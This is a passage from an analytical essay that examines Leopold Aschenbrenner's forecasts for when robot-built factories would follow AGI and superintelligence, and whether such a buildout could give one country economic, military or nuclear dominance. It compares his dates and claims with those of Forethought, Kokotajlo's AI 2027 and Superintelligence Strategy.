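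Fast growth would quickly use up room for a hundredfold expansion. At 30 per cent a year that room would last less than 18 years, and at two doublings a year a little over three. So Aschenbrenner's highest figure could hold only briefly, unless the factories became able to make far more from the same land and power.

How fast people could build is also uncertain. China has sustained growth of about 10 per cent a year and peaked at about 15, and Erdil and Besiroglu think doubling the peak rate is feasible with AI. But China was catching up by using methods other countries had already worked out. Some growth models leave out limits on building. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, assumes enough energy and hardware on the grounds that investment can overcome some of the shortages. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, does allow for inputs that investment can't expand, but leaves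 out the rules that might keep people in certain jobs.

Aschenbrenner expects regulation and public resistance to slow the robot factories without stopping them. Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the gains would be so large. They compare controls on AI to nuclear arms control, which has only partly limited the spread of weapons. They also note that smugglers defeated England's attempt to keep skilled workers and machines in the country during the Industrial Revolution.

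That example is about keeping a technology from spreading, which is hard because smugglers can carry a blueprint abroad. Refusing a building permit is easier to enforce, because a factory covering miles of desert is hard to hide. Aschenbrenner's argument that growth would be fast despite such refusals therefore depends on governments wanting the factories, and the main reason he gives for expecting this is rivalry with other countries.

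## When the essay expects the robot buildout, and how its early dates have held

Aschenbrenner never names the year when he expects robots to be able to build robot factories, which is when governments could first block or welcome them. He discusses these factories in his chapters on superintelligence and China. He gives dates for AI that works on computers and adds that robots might cause "a few years of delay", so readers who want a year for the factories have to add that delay to one of those dates.

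Aschenbrenner seems to have left the date of the robot buildout open on purpose. He presents the essay as the single most likely course of events for the rest of the 2020s, expects to have got important parts wrong, and calls the 2030s "a story for another time". Most of his schedules put the first factories built by robots just after 2030, where his detailed forecast stops.

### When AI would match a human researcher

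The essay's best-known date is the end of 2027, for AGI. Before then, Aschenbrenner expected models to outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. He also expected AI companies to be able to run huge numbers of systems comparable to junior software interns "in the next couple years", which from June 2024 means by about mid-2026.

Aschenbrenner gave a slightly later date when he talked to Patel. His best guess was that "true AGI" would need a training cluster drawing about 10 gigawatts, and he expected one in 2028, though it might be "pulled forward". In the essay, he thinks a smaller, earlier cluster costing $100 billion or less will probably be enough.

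The date also depends on unhobbling. In 2024 a model could reason usefully for the equivalent of a few minutes, and Aschenbrenner wanted it to keep going for the equivalent of months. He told Patel this could take between six months and three years. The slow end of that range is the middle of 2027, which leaves only a few months to spare before the end of the year.

### How long the step to superintelligence would take

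*Situational Awareness* contains more than one schedule for what follows AGI. The fast version has AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. The slower version allows for the last parts of a researcher's job being hard to automate:

- In 2026 or 2027, AI can replace an engineer but has blind spots elsewhere. It speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times.
- In 2027 or 2028, AI can do more than 90 per cent of a researcher's job. Research goes at least three times as fast, although people still hold up some of the work and a giant organisation of AI systems is hard to coordinate.
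- In 2028 or 2029, research goes at least ten times as fast and produces superintelligence.

In the later chapter *The Project*, which predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI, Aschenbrenner puts the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence in 2030.

| Schedule | AI research fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Second chapter, fast version | 2027 | 2028 |
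| Second chapter, slower version | about 2028 | 2028 or 2029 |
| *The Project* | by 2028 or 2029 | 2030 |
| Interview with Patel | 2028 | one or two years later |

For superintelligence, 2030 is a safer summary of Aschenbrenner's view than 2028. He says several times that it will exist by the end of the decade, and gives 2028 as the date if nothing goes wrong.

In the slower version, two-thirds of the progress comes in the last year. Algorithms normally gain half an OOM a year, so if research went two, three and then ten times as fast, for a year each, the gains would be 1, 1.5 and 5 OOMs. AI companies could therefore reach the first two stages on time and still be far from superintelligence if the tenfold speed-up never came.

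A year also leaves little time for training large models, which took several months each in 2024. Aschenbrenner expects companies to do only a handful of large training runs during the intelligence explosion, each including several orders of magnitude of improvements found in small experiments. Companies could also give up one of the five orders of magnitude of extra efficiency to finish a run in days.

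Aschenbrenner's dates leave little room for a deliberate pause. He thinks the leading country might have to stop for about six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe, which would stretch a one-year explosion to eighteen months. He says the country could do this with a two-year lead over its rivals, but not with a two-month lead.

### Which date the robot delay starts from

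Aschenbrenner says robots will lag behind, but doesn't say whether the delay starts when AI matches human researchers or when it becomes superintelligent.

In his second chapter, Aschenbrenner mostly suggests that the robot buildout would begin once there is superintelligence. He writes that fast progress will spread to other fields "as we get superintelligence", and lists robotics among the things that come next. But in the passage on robots, he says that "AGIs/superintelligences" will solve the problem, which leaves open whether AGI would be enough.

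He was clearer in the interview. Patel described a sequence in which AGI would at first work only on improving AI, which would lead to superintelligence, and the superintelligence would then develop robots. Aschenbrenner replied that it would be "a little bit more gradual". He said the most valuable uses of AI workers would be to improve AI and to solve robotics, and that they would solve robotics at some point during the intelligence explosion. On this account, robotics research starts as soon as there are automated researchers and runs alongside AI research.

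His definitions also support counting from AGI. If AGI is as good as an expert machine-learning researcher, and robotics is mostly a machine-learning problem, a hundred million copies should be enough to start on it. Superintelligence might still shorten the rest of the delay by designing better tests and production lines.

Even if robotics were solved during the intelligence explosion, robots wouldn't be in factories by the end of it, because the delay also includes the first production run. If the research took a year and overlapped with the intelligence explosion, companies would have a working design at about the time superintelligence arrived, but they would still have to make the robots.

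Aschenbrenner gives two hints that he expects the buildout to go quickly. In a footnote about how long businesses take to adopt new technology, he writes that companies will eventually be able to "bring in the humanoid robots" instead of redesigning a factory around a new tool. If so, the first robots could start work in existing buildings. In *The Project*, when he describes the dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence, he mentions AI systems and robots moving at 10 to 100 times human speed. He evidently pictures capable robots within the first few years, although he doesn't say how many.

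### The years this implies

The early case takes the fast schedule and assumes that robots take at most another year, perhaps because human engineers have already done much of the work. The middle case uses the slower schedules, with AGI in 2028, superintelligence in 2029 or 2030, and robots two or three years later. The late case puts AGI in 2030, superintelligence two years later, and robots three years after that.

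| Case | AGI | Superintelligence | Robot delay | Buildout starts, counting from AGI | Buildout starts, counting from superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2027 | 2028 | up to 1 year | 2027–2028 | 2028–2029 |
| Middle | 2028 | 2029–2030 | 2–3 years | 2030–2031 | 2031–2033 |
| Late | 2030 | 2032 | 3 years | 2033 | 2035 |

The middle case is the fairest reading of the essay, and it implies that robots would start building factories between about 2030 and 2033. Counting the delay from the start of the intelligence explosion instead of its end shifts these dates by one or two years, because Aschenbrenner expects the explosion to take that long.

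The buildout would start in these years, but a large effect on the economy would come later, even at the growth rates he predicts. An economy that began growing 30 per cent a year in 2032 would not double until the second half of 2034.

The middle case also assumes that each step takes about as long as Aschenbrenner thinks most likely. Adding up such guesses usually gives too early a date, because a step can run late by much more than it can run early. AGI could hardly arrive much before 2027 but could easily arrive ten years after it, and the robots could take decades. He similarly distinguishes the median date for AGI, which it is as likely to beat as to miss, from the most likely year. He says people can reasonably disagree about the median, but that the most likely year should be late in this decade or thereabouts. For the robot factories, the median should be later than the middle case.

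### Whether his other dates narrow the range

Several other dates in the essay seem to bear on the robots, but none of them settles the question.

In the PDF edition, Aschenbrenner's table of growth modes dates superintelligence "2030?". The date column gives the year when each kind of growth began to dominate the world economy. Taken literally, the entry means robots would already be driving most growth in 2030, the year he expects superintelligence to arrive. That would leave no time for the delay he describes on the same pages, so he probably entered his date for superintelligence instead.

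In *The Project*, he says that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s and will need to be replaced rather than modernised. Replacing an arsenal in a few years would be much easier with robot factories, so this prediction fits the middle case. But if hacking alone could defeat an older military, the arsenal could become obsolete before any robots were ready.

He gives an upper limit in his chapter on China, where he writes that "within at most a decade" the economy of the leading countries would be far ahead of the rest. If the decade starts with superintelligence in 2030, it ends in 2040. If the leader's economy grew by 30 per cent a year once robots started building factories, and a rival's by 5 per cent, the ratio of the leader's economy to the rival's would grow by a factor of about 4.5 by 2040 with a start in 2033, and about 2.3 with a start in 2036. So even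 a buildout that began in the mid-2030s might fit this forecast, depending on how big a lead he has in mind.

He also expects the 2030s to bring as much technological change as the whole twentieth century, and the world to be unrecognisable by the end of the decade. That requires robots at some point in the 2030s, but not by any particular year.

### If AGI doesn't come this decade

Aschenbrenner thinks a long delay is less likely than it looks. He used to spread his guess for when AGI would arrive over many decades, because nobody knows what it will take. He changed his mind, and argues in a section headed "It's this decade or bust" that the uncertainty is about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs, and that AI companies are passing through them unusually fast. He estimates that they will gain more than 10 orders of magnitude over the decade.

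Aschenbrenner doesn't think this pace can last, for three reasons. Companies have gone from spending very little on each model to spending billions, and a $1 trillion cluster is about as much as anyone could afford. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy. Chips have improved quickly because designers have adapted them to AI, which they can do only once. AI companies have also been hiring more and more researchers, but by the 2030s most talented people will already work in the field, though he is least certain of this point.

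If the 2020s don't produce AGI, Aschenbrenner expects a "long, slow slog". He writes that AGI might be a long way off if present growth doesn't reach it in the next five to ten years, or by 2029 to 2034. Adding three years for superintelligence and three for robots to the end of that range puts the robot buildout at 2040, the latest date the essay implies.

The length of any delay therefore depends on whether progress slows before AGI arrives. If AGI needs two more OOMs than Aschenbrenner thinks, AI companies would reach it about two years late at the present rate of roughly one OOM a year. If they ran out of easy gains first and progress became three times slower, those two OOMs would take about six years.

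### The forecasts that fall due by 2026

Several of Aschenbrenner's forecasts can be checked by the end of 2026, early enough to warn that his later dates might slip. The easiest to check is the one he gave Patel, that the largest training cluster would draw about a gigawatt by 2026. He expected 10 gigawatts in 2028. OpenAI's revenue was doubling about every six months, and in the essay he extends that trend "very naively" to forecast that a large technology company will be earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. Meeting both 2026 forecasts would help show that companies can keep paying for bigger clusters, but it would not show that the resulting models can do research.

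Aschenbrenner's date for interns, about mid-2026, is a more direct test. OpenAI set itself a similar goal of an automated research intern by September 2026.

An AI intern is still far from an AI that can replace a researcher. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, only three months after the end of 2027, but company targets often slip. The March 2028 date fits Aschenbrenner's slower schedule better than his fast one.

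On his slower schedule, AI should also be making research go 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027. A simple formula shows roughly how much of the work AI would have to do for that.

If AI does a fraction f of the work in no time, and people do the rest as slowly as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

AI would have to do a third of the work to make it go 1.5 times as fast, half to double the speed, and 90 per cent to make it ten times as fast. This formula is crude. The true speed-up would be higher if AI also helped people with the work they keep, but lower because supervising AI takes time and experiments still need chips. Aschenbrenner seems to allow for much of this delay, since he promises only a threefold speed-up or more once AI can do over 90 per cent of the work. His schedule gives AI about two years to get from a third of the work to nearly all of it, and the last parts are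 probably the hardest to hand over.

An early speed-up would be hard to see from outside the AI companies. By Aschenbrenner's figures, algorithms and bigger clusters each supply half of the growth in effective compute, so doubling the speed of algorithmic progress would make the total grow only 50 per cent faster. Most of the benefit would also appear later, in models the companies had yet to train.

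Even if all of these early forecasts came true, they wouldn't test the tenfold speed-up, which accounts for most of the progress in his forecast. OpenAI's target puts the automated researcher in 2028, the same year as the middle case, so there is no reason to move the range of 2030 to 2033 earlier because of it. If the target slips, the later half of the range becomes more likely.

### What a further delay would do to the robots

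If AGI arrived a year later than Aschenbrenner expects, the robot factories would arrive up to a year later too. The delay might well be shorter, because people are already working on robots and would continue in the meantime. For example, if AGI slipped from 2028 to 2030, and human engineers used those two years to shorten the gap between AGI and robots building factories from three years to two, robots would start building factories in 2032 instead of 2031, a delay of one year rather than two.

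A delay between AGI and superintelligence could matter much more. Aschenbrenner says that even without an intelligence explosion, another four or eight years of progress at the present rate would be dramatic. If superintelligence took that long to follow AGI in 2028, it would arrive between 2032 and 2036. Robots would then start building factories between 2034 and 2039 if developing them required superintelligence, but could still start in 2030 or 2031 if it required only a large supply of expert researchers.

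The kind of AI the robots need could change the date of the buildout by as much as eight years if the intelligence explosion is slow, but hardly at all if it takes one year. Aschenbrenner's remarks in the interview suggest that AI able to do the work of expert researchers would be enough, at least to solve the learning problem. If he is wrong, the date depends heavily on the tenfold speed-up in AI research, which nobody has yet seen.

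## How the essay links the buildout to economic and military dominance

Aschenbrenner cares when the robot factories arrive mainly because he expects the country that leads in AI to dominate the rest. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on competition with China, he argues that the leader would have far better weapons, because automated scientists would invent them quickly, and far more of them, because robot factories would multiply. He presents these advantages together, although the better weapons depend mostly on research rather than on robots.

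### Better weapons

Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine an army that goes through the twentieth century's military progress in less than ten years. It would start with horses, rifles and trenches and have tanks within a couple of years. Supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles would follow a couple of years later, and then stealth aircraft and precision weapons. He expects superintelligence to advance today's military technology at about this speed.

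Aschenbrenner illustrates the value of such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition fought Iraq. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. The coalition had about as many troops and tanks, or fewer, and was attacking prepared defences, which normally takes three to five times the defender's manpower. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided bombs, stealth, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

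Aschenbrenner says a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological lead in the Gulf War, and the arithmetic roughly supports him. If a century of progress happens in a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years at the old pace, a one-year lead about ten, and a six-month lead only five. He also finds it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive. The Gulf War comparison doesn't support this, but he argues that a few months during an intelligence explosion could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far above it.

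The Gulf War is also evidence against the importance of mass production, because the coalition won without superior numbers. If a technological lead is this decisive, the leader has little need for billions of drones. But the coalition's lead consisted of aircraft, tanks and bombs that factories had spent years producing, and a superintelligence that designed a better weapon would still need someone to make it. The war therefore suggests that a moderate quantity of much better weapons is enough. Factories with human workers might be able to supply that, and robots would be necessary only if those factories were too slow.

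### More weapons, and a larger economy

In a separate argument about numbers, Aschenbrenner describes robot factories producing millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He connects this to his forecast of growth of tens of per cent a year, which would let the leader's GDP "trounce" that of those behind within a decade.

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and for ten years the leader grows at 30 per cent a year and its rival at 2 per cent. The leader's economy grows to 13.8 times its original size and the rival's to 1.2 times, so the leader ends up about 11 times larger. If the leader grows at 10 per cent instead, it ends up only about twice as large. Both rates could count as tens of per cent a year, but only the higher one would justify a word like "trounce".

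The calculation also assumes that the rival has no robots for the whole decade. The table shows how much that assumption matters. Its last row is for an economy that doubles every year.

| Leader's growth | Leader's size relative to the rival after ten years, if the rival stays at 2% | The same, if the rival matches the leader's growth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 2.1 times | 1.3 times |
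| 30% a year | 11 times | 2.1 times |
| 100% a year | 840 times | 7.5 times |

A rival that started three years late and then grew just as fast would never catch up, but at 30 per cent annual growth it would remain nearly half the leader's size. A gap as large as Aschenbrenner describes would require either much faster growth or someone to keep the rival from copying the robots for most of a decade.

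A large economic lead also doesn't give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival, as Sam Winter-Levy, who works on national security and AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give way on matters Russia cares about enough. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but little influence over it. An elevenfold lead after ten years of explosive growth would be smaller than either of those leads.

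Aschenbrenner's economic forecast could come true without giving the leader dominance. The lead would matter more if it kept growing until rivals were economically negligible, or if the leader could use its extra output to defeat their nuclear weapons.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The research organisation Forethought examined the possibility of an ever-widening gap, leaving military force aside. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the observation that a lead in size doesn't change if every country grows at the same steady rate. But once AI and robots can do all the work, growth might speed up as an economy gets bigger. Forethought represents this with the formula

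Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k Y₀ t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets how strongly growth responds to size. The growth rate equals k times the current size of the economy, so doubling that size doubles the growth rate.

For example, if a leader starts at size 2 and a rival at size 1, and k is 0.05 with t in years, they initially grow at 10 and 5 per cent a year. After five years the leader has reached 4 and the rival 1.33, making the leader three times as large. After nine years the leader has reached 20 and the rival 1.82, making the leader 11 times as large. After ten years the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only the period before growth meets some physical limit. Within that period, a twofold lead becomes overwhelming even though both countries have the same technology.

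This version of the argument improves on Aschenbrenner's in that it doesn't need the rival's growth to stay at 2 per cent, but it assumes that countries don't trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded freely with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. It thinks AI could take the United States that far. Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

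Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries can copy the leader's technology. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it, which is one reason China and Japan were able to grow so quickly. The leader could try to guard its discoveries, but could hardly keep a rival from buying one robot and taking it apart.

Forethought also thinks that most of the robots may be outside the leading country. Superintelligent AI would be most valuable where it could direct people and machines, and most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad, where the systems might, for example, teach German workers to build robots with German machines. Each generation of robots would then build the next in the same country. The American government could ban these sales, but American companies would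 lose a great deal of revenue and their customers might turn to Chinese competitors.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely route is for an American-led bloc to extend its controls on chip exports. This is close to Aschenbrenner's hope that an alliance of democracies will lead, rather than the United States alone.

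A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputed its argument about copying. The commenter argued that once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy can get close to them. They thought a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or maybe months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The point about research secrets is fair, but it doesn't address the copying of robots that a company has already sold.

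### Nuclear weapons

If rivals can still destroy the leader's cities, the leader's wealth and better tanks are of limited use against them. Aschenbrenner recognizes this and claims that superintelligence would probably be enough to eliminate a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. He predicts what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a "strategic monopoly", in which a state removes its rivals' nuclear deterrents, rather than "subnuclear dominance", in which it can overpower them while their deterrents still work.

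Aschenbrenner describes several ways the leading country could disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. Better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines, as well as the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the enemy's territory and sabotage its weapons. Missile defence could stop any missiles that were left, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. There might also be entirely new technology, such as a way to switch off all the warheads from a distance.

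Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, argue against this in a Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* They gave more detail in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. They explain that deterrence rests on a "second strike", the ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. To prevent one, an attacker has to destroy all of the rival's weapons, cut the communications that would order a launch, or intercept the missiles after launch.

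Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar hardly works underwater, so searchers depend mostly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors, and underwater drones could patrol for them. But the search covers tens of millions of square miles, and the attacker has to find every submarine at the same time, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

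The defender's countermeasures can also be simple. A navy can play recordings of submarines to mislead an enemy listening for them. An army can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. So a country far behind in AI might still protect its weapons. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the attack to find out whether it would work.

Cyberattacks on command networks are closest to Aschenbrenner's idea that AI confined to computers might be enough for military dominance. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt those networks, though he finds the danger hard to assess. But some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them to retaliate, and the Soviet Union had a system designed to launch missiles automatically.

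Robot factories would help most with missile defence. Winter-Levy says that the United States has talked of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Attackers have an advantage because a decoy costs much less than an interceptor. Robots could change that balance if only one side had them, but if both sides did, decoys would get cheaper too. Aschenbrenner supports his claim with Israel's defence against 300 Iranian missiles, of which it and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent. But if those missiles had been nuclear, that rate would still have let three through. A rival could also avoid the defences, for example with a long-range nuclear torpedo like Russia's or a bomb that agents had smuggled in beforehand.

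Nuclear strategists disagree about the value of destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Many academics think an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would still be a disaster for the attacker, because the rest would devastate its cities. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could make nuclear threats more believable even without the certainty of success that Aschenbrenner predicts.

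Some writers hold views closer to Aschenbrenner's. Defense Priorities, a think tank, quotes the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in 2017 that new technology had made nuclear arsenals much harder to protect. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could upset the balance that has restrained the great powers since the 1950s. By contrast, Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites the researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through deception, and so may protect hidden weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors list the same kind of deception among the possible threats to deterrence, because it could also confuse a country under attack.

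Much of this disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly assume that rivals have time to react, though Lalwani concedes that a very fast jump in AI "could really change the calculus". Even then, they expect governments to need time to test new weapons and change their plans, and they doubt that a president would risk the country on an AI system's claim to have found every warhead. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and didn't use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

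Winter-Levy also argues that a country's rivals might not notice if AI got much better at analysing intelligence the country had already collected. They would notice an industrial explosion that filled the oceans with sensors and covered the country with missile defences, and they would have time to respond. Robot factories would make the leader stronger but also alert its rivals. The advantage that Aschenbrenner attributes to quick, secret breakthroughs is harder to get from a buildout that satellites can photograph.

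If Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons is right, the consequences could be bad even for the country that wins the race to AGI. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, argues that winning won't let a country rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI does threaten deterrence, the commentary argues, countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

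### The temptation to strike first

Aschenbrenner thinks the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", at least early on. He argues in a footnote that several countries will be racing to build superintelligence, and that the leader will soon be too far ahead to catch. The others will have a short time to disable its computing clusters before it uses superintelligence to gain a decisive physical advantage, such as drone swarms or an impenetrable missile defence.

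In this footnote, robots have a different role from the one they have in the rest of the chapter. Elsewhere, Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough on their own to give the leader its first advantage, through hacking, limited drone swarms and new biological weapons. Hacking needs no factories, and people could build a limited swarm in existing ones, so the leader wouldn't need robots for this. But in the footnote, the leader isn't safe until it has turned its intelligence into physical strength, and robots would do much of that work. The delay before robots arrive, which could last a few years, would then be dangerous, because rivals could act while the leader had the most valuable computers in the world and no new means of protecting them.

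Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states would act much earlier. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their prediction Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that seemed close to a strategic monopoly could expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project, and this threat should discourage states from seeking one.

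Hendrycks and colleagues describe steps a rival could take. It would begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that data centres depend on. Missile strikes would come next, though they think these would probably be unnecessary. They add that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long.

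Aschenbrenner would agree with them about how much is at stake, but he disagrees about whether the United States could keep its lead. He wants that lead to be about two years, so that at some point China can see that it will lose. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, partly to avoid last-minute sabotage attempts. But China would receive this offer just when it had the strongest reason to attack, and it would have to trust a promise that the United States would soon be able to break.

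But sabotage may not be as effective a deterrent as *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests. The American nuclear deterrent would protect the country's data centres from a missile strike, as long as deterrence worked at all. Covert sabotage is less dangerous for the attacker, but it may only delay the project, and the attacker has to know which project to target. Winter-Levy adds that national leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, but have much less idea how bad things would be if a rival won the race. That might make them hesitate to attack.

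### A lead in AI and a lead in factories

Rivals wouldn't need to attack if they could catch up before the robots arrived. Aschenbrenner describes leads of months or perhaps two years, but he expects robots to lag behind purely digital AI by up to a few years. Suppose the United States reached superintelligence in 2030, China reached it six months later, and robots able to build factories took two years to develop. For the last 18 months of those two years, both countries would have superintelligence but neither would have the robots.

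China might not need its own breakthrough, because AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*, which responds to Aschenbrenner by name. Aschenbrenner agrees, which is why he wants the labs locked down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a slight lead is enough for dominance, since AI may improve so smoothly that no single advance lets the leader control everyone one step behind. They add that slow progress in robotics may keep the leader from manufacturing new weapons fast enough to benefit from its lead.

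If both sides had roughly equal AI, the contest would depend on who could build more, and China has a large advantage there. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). The United States came second with nearly 38,500, about a ninth as many, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026), a Greek article on the same survey. Together with its allies Japan, South Korea and Germany, it installed about 130,000, little more than a third of China's total.

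Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 per cent of the robots installed in China in 2025, and that the International Federation of Robotics expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year through 2029. Chinese factories had 2,027,000 robots at work in 2024, twice as many as three years before, according to the federation's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025).

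China looks much less automated relative to the size of its workforce. The Robot Report, a trade publication, gives it 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea, and the United States also ranks ahead of it. China has about two million robots, so this ratio implies some 120 million factory workers. Aschenbrenner expects a stage before robots are ready when AI systems direct human workers, and such a large workforce would be an advantage then.

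Almost all of these machines do fixed jobs, and nobody knows how well a country's skill at making them would carry over to robots that can build a factory. Still, making either kind takes motors, gearboxes, metal parts and people who can run an assembly line.

Aschenbrenner makes a similar concession about data centres. He writes that if China can do one thing better than the United States, it is building, and notes that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He uses this to warn that China might win the race to build computing clusters. He doesn't apply it to robot factories, although they depend on construction and manufacturing at least as much as data centres do.

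His best reply is that a big enough head start in robots would overcome any advantage in existing factories. How big the head start must be depends on the growth rate. If American robot production started at a ninth of China's and doubled every year, which is about how fast Forethought expects physical capital to grow soon after AGI, it would match China's present output in a little over three years. At 30 per cent a year, it would take about eight and a half years. Both figures assume that China's production stays flat, but a China only six months behind in AI would be building its own robot factories for almost all of that time.

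## Rival views on how the robot buildout would begin and when

Aschenbrenner expects robots to follow a few years after AI that works only on computers, which puts the first robot-built factories between about 2030 and 2033. Other forecasters disagree with him about the length of this delay, and some doubt that superintelligence has to come first. The shortest delay they forecast is about a year, and one sceptic thinks AI may never manage without human workers.

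### Converting the car factories

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In the scenario, a superintelligent system is directing the construction of robot factories by the middle of 2028.

He explained the reasoning in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in October 2025. AI companies want to automate their own research before anything else, so when superintelligence arrives, most people will still be doing their jobs much as they do today. A lack of machines and physical labor will then limit what the companies can do, so they will want robots whether their aim is to make money or to beat China.

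Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to learn to control robots very quickly. By his definition, it learns from as little data as a person does, so it could steer a machine like Tesla's Optimus through a welding job and then move on to the next task. He thinks building enough robots will take longer. Robots and cars probably need similar parts and materials, so a company that owned superintelligence would buy or partner with car factories and convert them. The factories would make humanoids, mining and construction robots, vehicles and machine tools. At first millions of people would do the work in special economic zones where governments had waived the usual rules, and AI would tell unskilled workers through their phones where each part went.

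He bases his estimate of the speed on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to aircraft and production grew by orders of magnitude. He guesses that superintelligent managers could do the same about five times faster. He argues that Elon Musk may build up factories twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so human managers evidently haven't reached a limit, and that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow habits would slow the buildout. "Enormously," he said. "That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." He added that the wartime record already includes such obstacles. Rodriguez wrote in her summary that robots would create a new economy "in months", which is a little faster than his own figure.

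The five-fold guess is the weakest part of the argument. Musk's example suggests that management matters a great deal, but a good manager mostly cuts the waiting between steps and does less to shorten the time a furnace or machine tool needs. The wartime starting point also assumes wartime urgency. If people could convert an industry in five years during a war and ten in peacetime, a five-fold speed-up would cut those times to one year and two. Kokotajlo expects the urgency to be there, because a country that held back while its rival built robots would lose wars, and superintelligent advisers would tell its leaders so. He also looked into the minerals that critics had suggested would run short and found none scarce enough to change his conclusion.

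Even in 2025 he didn't treat 2028 as the most likely date. He had moved his median for AGI to 2028 while still writing the scenario, and to 2029 by the time of the interview. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's dates slightly earlier again. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July 2026 interview, give the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research.

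None of these updates gives a date for the robots. But the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if governments do nothing to stop it. Adding a year for the factories gives 2031, which is within Aschenbrenner's window. Kokotajlo expects a shorter delay between superintelligence and the robots than Aschenbrenner does, but his date for superintelligence is now at the late end of Aschenbrenner's range.

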